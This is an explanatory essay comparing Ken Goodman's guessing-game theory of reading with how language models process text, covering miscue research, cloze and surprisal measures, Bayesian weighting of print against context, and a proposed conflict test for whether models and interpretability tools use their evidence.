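# Do language models read by prediction? Ken Goodman's psycholinguistic guessing game as an analogy, and its limits for interpretability

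## Goodman's claim about reading, and how a language model takes in text

In 1967, the American education researcher Ken Goodman described reading as a "psycholinguistic guessing game" (psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language). He argued that skilled readers pick up a few cues from the page rather than every letter or word. They guess the rest from what they know of the language and the subject, and look again when the guess stops making sense. Many teachers adopted the idea, and psychologists have disputed it for half a century.

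Goodman's idea has a new use with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers train them to predict. Given some text, such a program computes how likely each possible next word is. This raises the question of whether it "reads" the text in anything like Goodman's sense. The question matters in practice because a good enough guesser often gives the right answer without having used the evidence, and the answer alone does not reveal this. Researchers in interpretability, who try to work out what goes on inside a model, therefore need to know whether the model used its input, and whether their own tools have used the model's internal state or have only produced a likely-sounding description of it.

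### The 1967 paper

Goodman began researching reading in 1962, when he came to Wayne State University in Detroit. He listened to children read aloud and noted where their words differed from the text. In *Reading Miscues*, Goodman (1988) recalled presenting his model at a meeting of the American Educational Research Association and then publishing it in "a relatively obscure journal" as *Reading: A Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*.

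Goodman set out to refute what he called a common sense notion, that reading is a precise process in which the reader perceives and identifies letters, words and larger units exactly, in detail and in order. He thought both main schools of teaching held some version of it. Teachers of phonics, who show children how letters stand for sounds, wanted them to identify letters exactly, while teachers of the "whole word" method, who have children memorise words by sight, wanted them to identify whole words exactly.

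Goodman proposed instead that reading is a selective process. Readers use only some of the available cues, which they select based on what they expect. They make tentative decisions, then confirm, reject or refine them as they read on. In his view, efficient readers are skilled at choosing the fewest, most productive cues needed to guess correctly the first time.

A cue is any information that helps a reader identify a word, and Goodman distinguished three kinds. Suppose a child is reading "She poured the milk into the g…" and has made out only the first letter of the last word. That letter is a graphic cue, which comes from the print. The grammar of the sentence requires a noun or something that leads up to one, which is a syntactic cue. People pour milk into containers, which is a semantic cue. Together these cues make "glass" a likely guess before the child has looked at the other four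 letters. The method depends on redundancy, meaning that the three kinds of cue overlap so much in ordinary text that a reader can do without much of any one kind. But Goodman wrote that without graphic input there would be no reading.

The paper sets out the process as a cycle of eleven steps, which condense to five:

1. The eyes move along the line and stop at a point. Some of the print is in sharp focus and some is a blur at the edges.
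2. The reader picks up graphic cues, guided by earlier choices, by knowledge of the language and by learned strategies. The resulting mental image is partly what the reader sees and partly what the reader expected to see.
3. The reader searches memory for related sounds, grammar and meanings, and makes a guess that agrees with the graphic cues picked up so far. If no guess comes, the reader goes back to the remembered image, and after that to the page, for more cues.
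4. The reader tests the guess against the grammar and sense of what came before. If it does not fit, the eyes travel back to find where things went wrong, and reading starts again from there. If the reader cannot find the place, reading goes on in the hope of a cue that will clear the matter up.
5. If the guess fits, the reader adds it to the meaning built up so far and forms expectations about what lies ahead, which guide the next round of sampling.

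In step 4, the reader tests whether the guess fits the grammar and sense of the sentence. The guess has already had to agree with the few letters the reader sampled, so a wrong word that fits both those letters and the sentence will pass.

Thomas Bever, a psycholinguist sympathetic to Goodman, gives the print a larger role in determining what the reader perceives. In *All Language Understanding is a Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*, he interprets the theory as a case of "analysis by synthesis", a scheme that Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens first proposed for speech recognition. The reader uses a few cues to form a hypothesis about the sentence, works out what wording that hypothesis would produce, and compares this wording with the input. In Bever's example, a reader fails to make out several letters of "the dog barked loudly". The remaining letters fit "toe dig marked lovely" equally well,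 but that string makes no sense, so the reader goes back and revises the guess about what the letters were. This influence of meaning on perception was the radical part of Goodman's proposal. In Bever's interpretation the influence is limited, because the guesser "does not hallucinate the entire input" and has to account for enough of the letters. Neither Bever nor Goodman specified how many letters are enough, and much of the later argument depends on this.

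### Miscues and what Goodman inferred from them

Goodman's evidence came from readers' mistakes, spoken responses that differ from the printed text. He called them miscues because he did not want a word that implied fault. He reasoned that a correct response hides how the reader arrived at it. When a child reads "your" correctly, an observer cannot tell whether the child identified four letters or guessed. An incorrect response comes from the same process, so the way it differs from the print shows what information the reader was using.

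Goodman's main example is a fourth-grade boy reading aloud from a sixth-grade schoolbook. The story was new to him and, by design, slightly too hard. At one point the boy read "the" where the page had "your". Goodman pointed out that the two words look nothing alike but do the same grammatical job, since both signal that a noun follows. Either the boy expected a word of that type and supplied one without attending to the print, or he took "your" as a grammatical signal and ignored its shape. He did not correct himself, and on Goodman's account he had no reason to, because the sentence was still grammatical and meant much the same. On the common sense view, the mistake can only be carelessness, since the boy had already read both words correctly in the same sentence.

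The boy also read "hoped" for "opened", and this time he corrected himself. The guess was reasonable, since the words look alike and both are verbs, but it did not fit the rest of the sentence. Goodman took the correction as an example of the testing stage.

The boy read "Study word meanings first" as "Study what it means". After "Study", he kept only the stem "mean" and the first letter of "word" and rebuilt the rest, so misread letters explain hardly any of the change. It fits Goodman's view that someone reading aloud recovers meaning from the print and produces speech at the same time. A reader who understands the meaning may put it in his own words, giving a nearly correct paraphrase instead of an accurate transcription.

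The last example comes from a child at a much earlier stage, who read "train" as "toy". The child clearly used the print, since both words begin with "t". Both are also nouns that fit a story for small children. Goodman used beginners like this one to argue that the guessing game starts early. The child already combines letters with grammar and meaning, but less skillfully than the older boy.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that children reading aloud only convert letters into words in sequence, since that process should produce errors that look like the print, and "the" doesn't look like "your". They are much weaker evidence for the particular mechanism Goodman proposed. "The" is the most common word in English, and in one transcribed story used in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, guessing "the" at every position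 would have been right 6% of the time. A reader who falls back on the most frequent word would also say "the" for "your", without any sampling strategy. Similarly, a child who can decode only the first letter of a word and has to guess the rest could also say "toy". In that case the error would be evidence of how a child copes with weak decoding, not of how a fluent adult reads.

Another difficulty is that, by Goodman's own account, the miscue research supported the model while the model "served as the theoretical base" of the taxonomy he used to sort the miscues. This is not improper in itself, since most sciences use some theory to classify their data. But the taxonomy sorts errors by their graphic, syntactic and semantic relation to the print, and nearly any wrong word is related to the right one in at least one of those ways, so the taxonomy will seldom identify a miscue that the model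 could not explain.

Goodman did not think accuracy was the point of reading. In *At a Loss for Words*, the journalist Emily Hanford describes interviewing him when he was 91. He argued that a child who says "pony" where the page has "horse" will still follow the story. Hanford objected that a pony is not a horse and that the letters spell "horse". She also describes a first-grader named Rodney, who came to a page with a picture of a girl licking an ice cream and a dog licking a bone. The text was "My little dog likes to eat with me." Rodney said "My dog likes to lick his bone" and went on without noticing the mistake. His sentence is fluent, grammatical and consistent with the picture, but after the first few words almost none of it comes from the print. A listener without the book could not have known that he had misread it. Plausible guesses of this kind matter for language models too,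 because an output can fit the context, and may even be correct, without depending on the evidence it is supposed to report.

Goodman's account and a similar one that the New Zealand psychologist Marie Clay developed independently gave rise to "three-cueing", a method in which teachers coach beginners to rely on pictures, context and syntax (Schwartz, 2025, *More States Are Taking Aim at a Controversial Early Reading Method*). Hanford and other critics say that it trains children in the habits of poor readers. At least eight American states considered or passed bills against it in their 2025 sessions, and in September 2026 the House of Representatives voted to give the rival "science of reading" priority in some federal grants (Schwartz, 2026, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House*).

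### Five claims in one

The classroom dispute is about how to teach beginners, and a method based on an accurate account of experts can still be bad for beginners. Goodman meant his theory to describe skilled adult reading. The abstract of his *Psycholinguistic Universals in the Reading Process* is about "the proficient reader", for whom written language runs parallel to speech, and it calls the essential characteristics of reading universal. The theory's claims about skilled reading can be true or false independently of one another, so it helps to consider them separately.

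1. **Readers sample.** They use only some of the print available to them. Evidence that skilled readers process nearly every letter would count against this.
2. **Expectation steers the sampling.** What a reader already expects decides which parts of the print the reader picks up. Readers might sample without any such steering, for instance by skipping short words whatever the context.
3. **The guess comes first and the print confirms it.** This is a claim about order. The rival view is that readers identify the word from its letters and then fit it into the sentence, with context helping only at that later stage.
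4. **Skill means needing fewer graphic cues.** As children improve, in the words of the 1967 paper that Hanford quotes, they use "increasingly fewer graphic cues".
5. **Errors reveal the normal process.** Wrong responses and right ones come about in the same way.

The fourth is the boldest, and later experiments on human readers undermined it most. The fifth is the assumption that lets Goodman treat miscues as evidence at all. If readers guess mainly when the ordinary process has failed, then a collection of miscues, however large, records only that fallback and doesn't show how people read the words they get right.

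Someone can also accept a mild version of the whole theory while rejecting most of the list. Hardly anyone doubts that context helps people understand what they read. Marilyn Adams, a psychologist who reviewed the research on learning to read, told Hanford that a diagram of the three cues made perfect sense to her as a picture of how readers arrive at meaning. She objected to teachers who thought it showed how readers identify the words on the page.

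### How a language model takes in text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually a single token, and rarer ones are split into several. Before the model runs, a separate program divides the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and psychologists of reading have used extensively, has a list of about 50,000 tokens.

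In this respect the model is unlike any human reader. It has no blurred edge of vision and no first letter that arrives ahead of the rest. Where Goodman's beginner may have made out a "t" and supplied "toy", the model receives the number that stands for "train", complete and exact, and it receives every other token in the passage in the same way. (Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, are a partial exception. Given a photograph of a page, such a model has to get the words out of the picture, and then it can misread them.)

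The training task is next-token prediction. For each position in a huge body of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its list, on the basis of the tokens that came before. Wilcox (2025), in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, illustrates this with the opening "For a long time I went to bed", after which "early", "late", "after" and "in" each have some chance of coming next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that really followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that this token would have come out as more probable. Repeated over billions of positions, the adjustments reduce the quantity

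*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token given the ones before it. GPT-2 could take account of at most 1,024 earlier tokens at a time. Current models handle far longer texts, and developers train them further after this stage so that they follow instructions, but the same kind of prediction remains the base. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argue that one cannot understand the strengths and weaknesses of these systems without keeping that training task in view.

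The model computes the probabilities from the input through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer then computes new versions of the vectors from the previous ones. *Prediction as a basis for skilled reading* (Cevoli, Watkins and Rastle, 2022) used the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

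Attention passes information from one position to another. In each layer, the computation at one position can use the vectors at earlier positions, and the model calculates for each input how much weight to give each earlier position. This is how context affects a word's representation. Cevoli and colleagues give the example of "bark", which has one vector in a passage about a dog and another in a passage about a tree.

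Attention is the closest thing in a language model to the selective sampling Goodman described, but it operates on tokens the model has already received in full. A low attention weight on a token in one layer does not mean the token had no influence, because its information may have passed through other positions or layers.

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to some property of the input or the planned output, such as the passage being in French or the next word needing to be a plural noun. Finding a feature shows that the information is present at that point in the model. To find out whether the model's output depends on that information, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes as expected.

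### Cloze probability and surprisal

To compare people with models, researchers need a measure of how predictable a word is, and two are in common use.

The older one goes back to 1953, when Wilson Taylor deleted words from passages and asked readers to restore them. He called this the cloze procedure, after "closure" in Gestalt psychology, and intended it as a test of how readable a text was. Researchers studying prediction usually show people the beginning of a text and ask for the next word. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who supply it.

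Surprisal comes from a probability that a model has computed. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of a word given its context:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | context).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that was certain to appear has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit.

Cevoli and colleagues use the sentence "The elephant drank using its long …" as an example of a context that leaves little room for doubt. If 80 out of 100 people continue it with "trunk" and nobody says "straw", the cloze probabilities are 0.8 and 0. If a model gives "trunk" a probability of 0.5 and "straw" a probability of 0.001, their surprisals are 1 bit and about 10 bits. If the model splits "trunk" into two tokens, the word's probability is the probability of the first token multiplied by that of the second given the first, and its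 surprisal is the sum of the two tokens' surprisals.

The zero for "straw" shows a weakness of cloze. People asked for one word give a likely one, so the measure cannot distinguish slightly odd words from absurd ones. Cevoli and colleagues compared the two measures on the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages for which 470 people had done the cloze task word by word. Cloze probability was zero for 32% of the words, whereas GPT-2 gave every word a probability above zero. For this reason surprisal has become the standard measure in work on reading. It is also directly linked to the training task described above, because the quantity *L* is the average surprisal of the tokens in the text, up to the choice of logarithm. Developers therefore train a language model to make its average surprisal on real text as low as possible.

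The same comparison gives a rough idea of how often the next word can be guessed from context alone. On average the participants named the right word 22% of the time, and the best of them managed 56%. GPT-2's most probable word was right 31% of the time, and the right word was among its ten most probable 61% of the time. Cevoli and colleagues consider these rates high enough to answer the objection that ordinary language is too unpredictable for readers to bother predicting it. Getting one word in four or five from context would help a reader, but the reader would still need the print to identify the large majority of words. For Goodman's guessing game to succeed, most guesses must therefore include a good deal of graphic information by the time the reader commits to them.

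Early arguments over cloze also resembled the argument over miscues, because examiners had to decide whether to accept a synonym for the missing word. In *Fill in the Blank*, Muhlbauer sees this as an unresolved question about whether the test measures understanding of a passage or recovery of the author's exact words. Goodman would have accepted synonyms, given his example of pony and horse.

### The comparison

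Goodman's reader settles on words by using expectations from grammar, meaning and general knowledge in place of some of the evidence in the print. A language model also has evidence, the tokens in its input, and very strong expectations about text from its training. When someone asks it to copy out a passage, answer a question about a document or transcribe a photographed page, its answer may depend on what the input contains or, as with Rodney and the bone, may be what the model would have produced for almost any input of that kind.

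The analogy also applies to some of the tools that researchers use to study models. These tools describe a model's activations in words, so the activations take the place of the print. A tool that has learned what activations usually mean, or that can see the text the model was processing, could give a fluent and sensible description while making little use of the activations themselves.

Goodman was writing about people, and there is no settled literature comparing his account of reading with language models. Anyone making the comparison has to draw on research on reading, language models and interpretability, whose authors mostly do not cite one another on this point. Cevoli and colleagues use GPT-2 and eye-tracking to argue that prediction guides skilled readers' eyes. Goodman would have recognised this thesis, but they do not discuss him. Oh and Linzen (2026) start from the premise that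 humans and language models both predict upcoming words, and examine how well language models can serve as models of humans.

The closest work is *Multimodal Shannon Game with Images* (Zouhar, Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2023), which mentions the psycholinguistic guessing game in a sentence on earlier research and then reports an experiment in which people and GPT-2 played a similar game. In the Shannon game, which dates from the early 1950s, a player guesses the next letter or word of a text, sees the answer, and moves on to the next. Zouhar and colleagues gave 17 sentences, nearly all of them image captions, to 24 volunteers with advanced but non-native English. Depending on the condition, volunteers saw only the preceding words or also saw a picture, parts of it, or a list of the objects in it. GPT-2 cannot take images, so it played with the words alone and with the words plus the list.

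The list helped both the volunteers and GPT-2. The volunteers were more confident and rated their guesses as closer to correct, and GPT-2 improved slightly. But the volunteers and GPT-2 agreed less after they had the list than before. The correlation between human and GPT-2 accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.45, and the correlation for confidence fell from 0.38 to 0.25. The size of the drop means little, because there were so few sentences and the volunteers marked their own guesses. The result is still a reason for caution, because people and a model can both benefit from a cue but use it differently, and a score for correct guesses would not show the difference.

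Muhlbauer is similarly cautious about the historical link between the two fields. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, was trained to restore hidden words from the text on both sides, and its developers named Taylor's cloze task, a procedure for testing schoolchildren, as the precedent. Muhlbauer treats the resemblance as a clue to where the method came from, not as evidence that readers and models do the same thing. The comparison with Goodman needs particular care because "prediction" is the usual name both for his reader's guess at a word already on the page and for a model's calculation, during training, of probabilities for a word it has not yet received.

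## What "prediction" must mean for the comparison to hold

Writers on reading and language models use "prediction" in three senses. It can mean a language model's training objective, which is to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It can mean the output the trained model produces when someone uses it. It can also mean identification, in which readers use expectation to work out the word they are currently looking at. Goodman's theory is about identification, while the usual descriptions of language models are about the objective or the output.

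*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) distinguishes a model's training objective from its output. During training, the model receives the true earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have guessed wrong, which researchers call teacher forcing. In use, the model receives its own earlier output instead, and the software either picks the most probable next token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A bad guess therefore becomes part of the model's input in use, but not during training.

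The model doesn't have to identify the earlier tokens in either case. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the model has to continue "The Earth revolves around the …", and it is given those five words exactly. Goodman's reader would still be guessing at them, and might misread "revolves" as "rotates" because "rotates" starts with the same letter and makes sense there.

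Short summaries tend to merge these meanings. The US National Science Foundation article *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes models as good predictors and says that prediction is also part of how people understand language. Like Oh and Linzen's premise, this is reasonable for upcoming words, but it does not explain how readers identify the word they are looking at.

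Psychologists have had similar trouble with the term. Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015), in *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?*, found researchers arguing at cross-purposes because they meant different things by it. In the minimal sense, prediction means only that context has changed the state of a person's language system before the next word arrives. Kuperberg and Jaeger think this follows logically from the fact that predictable words are easier to process. A stronger claim is that readers "pre-activate" likely words, so that an expected meaning readies the matching sounds or letters in advance. An even stronger claim is that readers commit to a prediction, updating their interpretation as if the expected word had already come, and have more difficulty if it doesn't.

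A language model predicts in the minimal sense, because its activations after "She poured the milk into the" differ from those after another opening. Goodman's account requires more, because on Bever's interpretation the meaning a reader expects alters what the reader sees in the letters. For a model to read as Goodman described, its expectations would have to affect how it identifies its input.

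### Why training to predict does not make a model read by guessing

A training objective scores a model's outputs, so it rewards any computation that produces good probabilities, whether that computation uses the input closely or makes a stock guess. Suppose a letter opens with "Dear Mrs Okonkwo-Reilly" and repeats the name near the end. General knowledge of letters gives that surname almost no chance, so to predict it the second time, a model has to use the exact tokens from the first line. A few words later the letter may close with "Yours sincerely", which a model could predict in almost any formal letter without using the details of this one.

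Scott Alexander makes a more general version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Similarly, training selects for whatever internal machinery makes a model predict well, and that machinery may be of any kind. Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far on curves in a six-dimensional space. It compares these quantities by what amounts to rotating the curves, which is closer to measuring the input than to guessing at it.

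Alexander also holds that the brain learns by predicting its next sensation, a theory known as predictive coding. Some neuroscientists have cited language models as evidence for it, because the models' activations predict brain activity well in people listening to speech. Antonello and Huth (2024) tested that inference in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They recorded the brain activity of five people listening to hours of podcast stories, and measured how well 97 representations of the words, taken from various language systems, predicted it.

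Representations that were better at predicting the next word did match the brain better, with a correlation of about 0.85. But the match was also strongly related to how well a representation transferred to other language tasks in general, and to English-to-German translation in particular. The link with translation doesn't show that the listeners were translating into German, so the link with prediction doesn't by itself show that they were predicting. Within a language model, the late layers, which are best at predicting the next word, also explained less of the brain activity than the middle layers. Antonello and Huth concluded that next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover useful features of language. Their data concern brains, but a system trained on prediction may likewise owe its success to features that are useful for many purposes.

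A system can appear to predict without doing so. Earlier studies had found that brain activity carries information about a word before the listener hears it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues, who ran the same test on two systems that cannot predict. One assigned each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, and the other represented only the sound. Both also carried information about upcoming words, because neighbouring words in real language depend on each other. Someone who has heard "Statue of" already has information about "Liberty" without having computed a prediction. Antonello recommends experiments that intervene on the system, since correlations alone cannot show which process produced them.

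### Weighing the print against the context

Identification has a standard mathematical description, which applies to people and machines alike. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the page has a certain word is

*P*(word | print, context) ∝ *P*(print | word) × *P*(word | context).

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the context alone makes each word. *P*(print | word) is the probability that the reader would pick up these marks if that word were on the page. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader multiplies the two terms for each candidate word, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that context does not affect how a given word looks in print.

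Suppose that, given the context, the next word is "house" with probability 0.9 and "horse" with probability 0.1. If the third letter, the only one that differs, is blurred, the marks on the page might be four times as likely if the word is "horse" as if it is "house". "Horse" then scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and "house" scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the probability of "horse" is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. The reader says "house", even though the print was better evidence for "horse". If the print is clear and favours "horse" by 1,000 to 1, "horse" scores 100 and "house" still scores 0.9, so the probability of "horse" is about 0.99.

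| How far the print favours "horse" | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 0.10 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.99 |

The print must favor "horse" by more than 9 to 1 to outweigh the context. If a reader with more experience of such passages gave "house" a prior of 0.99, the print would have to favor "horse" by more than 99 to 1. Requiring this stronger evidence is sensible as long as the reader's expectations are accurate, because "horse" really is rarer in such passages. But improving a system's predictions without improving its evidence makes it more likely to miss the unexpected word.

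Psychologists use this formula as a theory of what a good reader should do. Goldwater's lecture slides, *Cognitive Modeling*, present the hypothesis that recognising a word is an optimal decision of this kind, with the word's frequency and context both affecting the decision through the prior. Kuperberg and Jaeger explain that this would be optimal because both the input and the brain are noisy, so a reader who also uses stored knowledge will be right more often. They do not insist that the brain literally carries out the calculation.

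The formula also doesn't settle the order of events. A reader who guesses "house" and then checks the letters performs the same multiplication as one who identifies the letters and then considers the sentence. Goodman claimed that the guess comes first and his critics claimed that the letters do, but either order could produce every number in the table. The formula does capture how much each source of information counts, and the possible readers differ greatly in how much they rely on each.

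Goodman's skilled reader works near the blurred end of the scale by choice. If the page has "house" and a glance favours it by only 4 to 1, its probability in context is already 0.97, so looking harder would gain little. Goodman admired this efficiency, but an equally brief glance at "horse" leaves the reader saying "house". On the rival view, skilled readers decode print so quickly and accurately that they reach 1,000 to 1 or more before context could make much difference. Experiments on human readers are needed to decide between these accounts, since the formula is compatible with both.

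A text-only language model is an extreme case because its input leaves no uncertainty about which token it has received, so it doesn't need to guess. The probability of receiving the token for "horse" is 1 if the word is "horse" and 0 if it is "house". When the model receives that token, multiplying by 0 rules out "house", however strongly the context favours it.

Vision-language models can be anywhere on the scale. They convert a picture of a page into a series of vectors, often called image tokens. When a page gets many tokens, each covers a small area and can preserve the difference between a "u" and an "r", but that difference may shrink or disappear when fewer tokens have to represent the same print. A developer who halves the number of tokens may therefore push the model from the clear end of the scale towards the blurred end. There, the model fills the gap with its knowledge of language,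 which makes it the machine case most like Goodman's reader.

Text-only models can still face uncertainty about which word a writer meant. If someone types "hosue", the model receives the misspelling exactly but has to work out the intended word. The formula applies again, with the typed letters as the evidence and the intended word as the thing to identify. Expectation helps here, and a model that treats "hosue" as "house" is making a guess similar to those Goodman described. But the guess is about the writer's intention, and the model makes it with every typed character in its input.

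### Goodman's cycle and the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design of stacked layers and attention described earlier. Goodman's claim that readers sample the print has no counterpart in a standard transformer, which processes every token in its input, whether predictable or not. An agent, meaning a model that can operate other software, can choose where to look, for example by opening one file and not another or by enlarging part of an image. But that choice happens between runs of the model, and within each run the model still processes its whole input.

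Attention partly matches Goodman's claim that expectation steers sampling, because attention weights depend on the context. Antonello and Huth describe attention as a mechanism for selectively processing some parts of the input while ignoring others, much like Goodman's account of reading. But tokens that receive little attention are still available to the model, and a later layer may give them weight, whereas Goodman's reader has not taken in the print he skipped.

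The claim that the guess comes first and the print confirms it only partly fits a language model. A model does compute probabilities for each next token, but when it processes a passage that someone has supplied, the software normally discards the probabilities for all positions except the last. The next token comes from the passage whatever the model computed. The model also processes all the tokens of the passage in parallel, so its processing of the fifth token doesn't depend on a guess made at the fourth. Training does compare the model's guesses with the text, but it does so to adjust the model, not to help it identify a word.

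A trained model might still have learned to compare an expected token with the actual one. Attention lets the computation at one position use results computed at earlier positions, and these could include expectations about the current token. The design doesn't require this comparison, so experiments on a model's internals are needed to determine whether it makes one.

The contrast with Goodman is sharper when a model writes. His reader guesses a word, then tests it against the sense of the sentence and, if necessary, against the page. A model continuing a text has no page to check its guess against. It produces a token, the software adds that token to the input, and the model then treats it like any other. A model transcribing a photograph falls between these cases. It can use the picture at every step, but it also uses the words it has already written, so a wrong word early in a line changes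 what the context favours for the rest of the line.

Goodman's reader can also go back to earlier words. Kuperberg and Jaeger give the example "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid." Most readers at first take the soldiers to be giving the warning, then slow down at "conducted", which shows that the soldiers were the ones warned. Their eyes may return to "warned". In GPT-type models, each token can attend only to earlier ones (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), so "conducted" cannot change the vectors at "warned". The model can still interpret the sentence correctly, because the computation at "conducted" has access to "warned" and can work out the correct structure there. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also quote the sentence and correct itself in words, but neither process revises the earlier vectors.

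Goodman claimed that skilled readers need fewer graphic cues. This fails for text-only models, because a better model receives as many tokens as a worse one. The claim has a fair counterpart in vision-language models, where a model that knows the language better needs fewer image tokens to transcribe an ordinary page with a given accuracy. A developer could mistake this improvement in guessing for an improvement in reading.

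The remaining claim is that errors reveal the normal process. This fits a transformer better than a person in one respect, because the same layers run in the same order whether the answer is right or wrong. But different inputs can activate different features, so an error on a strange passage may come from a computation the model rarely uses.

### The best case for the analogy

A defender of the analogy can point out that tokens hide spelling from the model. A model that receives "horse" as a single token gets one number rather than five letters. If someone asks for the third letter, the model cannot look it up in its input and has to rely on an association it learned in training between that token and its spelling. The model resembles a reader who recognises a familiar word as a whole and supplies the letters from memory. The answer may be very reliable, but in Goodman's terms the letters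 come from the reader's knowledge and not from the print.

The strongest resemblance, though, is in models trained on masked words. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) calls ordinary next-word training a "cloze-like task", but readers in Wilson Taylor's 1953 procedure saw the words on both sides of each gap, whereas a next-token model has only those before it. Taylor also deleted words mechanically or at random. Andy Matuschak emphasises in his notes on Taylor's paper that this set the method apart from the usual school exercise, in which a teacher chooses the missing words to test particular knowledge.

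BERT's training is close to Taylor's procedure on both counts. Devlin and colleagues used a program that chose 15% of the tokens at random for the model to restore and replaced 80% of those with a marker showing only that a word was missing. Restoring the replaced tokens is a cloze task in the full sense, but it isn't reading in Goodman's sense, because he held that reading requires graphic input.

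The program left half of the other 20% unchanged and replaced the other half with random tokens from the model's list of 30,000. "My dog is hairy" might stay as it was or become "my dog is apple", with nothing to mark the change. The model sees a word that may be wrong and has to weigh it against the context.

At a chosen position without a marker, the program shows the true token half the time and a random one the other half. Any particular wrong token therefore appears about 30,000 times less often than the true one. By the formula above, an ideal reader should accept "apple" unless the context makes some other word more than about 30,000 times as likely. The context might well make "hairy" that much likelier than "apple". This kind of training does teach a text model to override its input based on context, but only in extreme cases.

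Random tokens made up 1.5% of BERT's training text. When Devlin and colleagues trained a version that always used the mask marker instead, it scored 84.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 84.2% for the standard version. The part of BERT's training that most resembles Goodman's game therefore contributed little to its success on that test. GPT-type models, which now dominate, have no such step in their basic training.

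### Deriving the conflict test

A correct answer on predictable text gives very little information about how the reader reached it. In the earlier passages, "house" has a prior of 0.9. If it also appears 90% of the time, someone who never looks at the page and always says "house" will be right 90% of the time. A reader with blurred print will do equally well if the print supports the true word by 4 to 1 in four glances out of five and the wrong word by 4 to 1 in the other, because evidence of that strength never outweighs the context. A reader with clear print that supports the true word by 1,000 to 1 will be right about 99.9% of the time. A correct answer is therefore only 1.11 times as likely from the reader with clear print as from the one who never looks, and this ratio gets closer to 1 as the word becomes more predictable.

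Ordinary text contains many unpredictable words, and a system that only guessed would soon get them wrong. GPT-2's best guess on the Provo passages, for instance, was right less than a third of the time. An accurate transcription of a long, unfamiliar document is therefore good evidence that a system used the document. It is only weak evidence that the system read any particular predictable word, and if the same document was in the training data, it may be weak evidence for the other words too.

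A conflict test solves this problem by using only cases where context and evidence disagree. If every page in the test has "horse" where the context favours "house", the person who never looks scores zero and the careful reader still scores 99.9%. Goodman waited for such conflicts to show up in miscues, but this test creates them deliberately, and every answer is informative, including the correct ones. Rodney's picture book was an accidental example, since the drawing suggested one sentence and the print gave another.

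Such a test needs controls. The experimenter has to hide the word and ask for a guess to find out what the context favours. The word also has to be shown without its context to check that it is legible. If a vision-language model cannot tell "horse" from "house" in isolation, its failure in a sentence may reflect poor image quality rather than too much trust in context. The instructions matter too, since an exact copy should say "horse" even though a user who asked for corrections may prefer "house".

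Even with these controls, the final answer is a coarse measure. In the worked example, the blurred print raised the probability of "horse" from 0.10 to 0.31, but the reader still scores zero on "horse", just like the person who never looks. With a language model, an experimenter can often examine the probabilities and detect an influence too weak to change the answer. Conflict may also change the behaviour under study. Kuperberg and Jaeger suggest that people rely on prediction more or less depending on how reliable they think their knowledge and the input are. A reader who notices several strange words may start to look more carefully, or may decide that the text is full of misprints and trust it less.

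The same logic applies to a tool that describes a model's activations, with the activations as the evidence and the surrounding text as the context. A text-only model's wrong answer about its input needs a different explanation from Rodney's. If the model writes "house" when its input contained the token for "horse", it cannot have misread the word. The token lost its effect somewhere in the model, and we can't tell where from the answer alone.

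## Experiments on human readers: how much skilled reading depends on context

If Goodman's theory is right and skilled readers work from a few cues and a good guess, they should suffer more than beginners without context, and they should hardly notice changes to letters they would not have sampled. If the rival theory is right and they identify words quickly and accurately from the print, they should read well without context and slow down when the letters are wrong. Psychologists have tested both theories since the 1970s. Goodman tried a simple comparison himself three years before he published his theory.

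### Words in lists and words in stories

Goodman tested the belief, held by many teachers, that children can read words in a story that they cannot read in a list. *A linguistic study of cues and miscues in reading* (Goodman, 1964) describes a random sample of 100 Michigan children from the first three grades, who each read a list of words taken from a story and then the story itself. According to *Ken Goodman on His Life in Reading* (Goodman, 2000), in the story, first-graders correctly read two-thirds of the words they had missed in the list, and third-graders correctly read four-fifths.

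Goodman's study had a budget of $250, and he did not think it mattered much to anyone else. After its publication in 1965, it became a standard reference for the view that context helps children read words, which Goodman said he found amusing.

The design is flawed because every child read the list first, and so had recently tried to read every word in the story. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from having had time to think.

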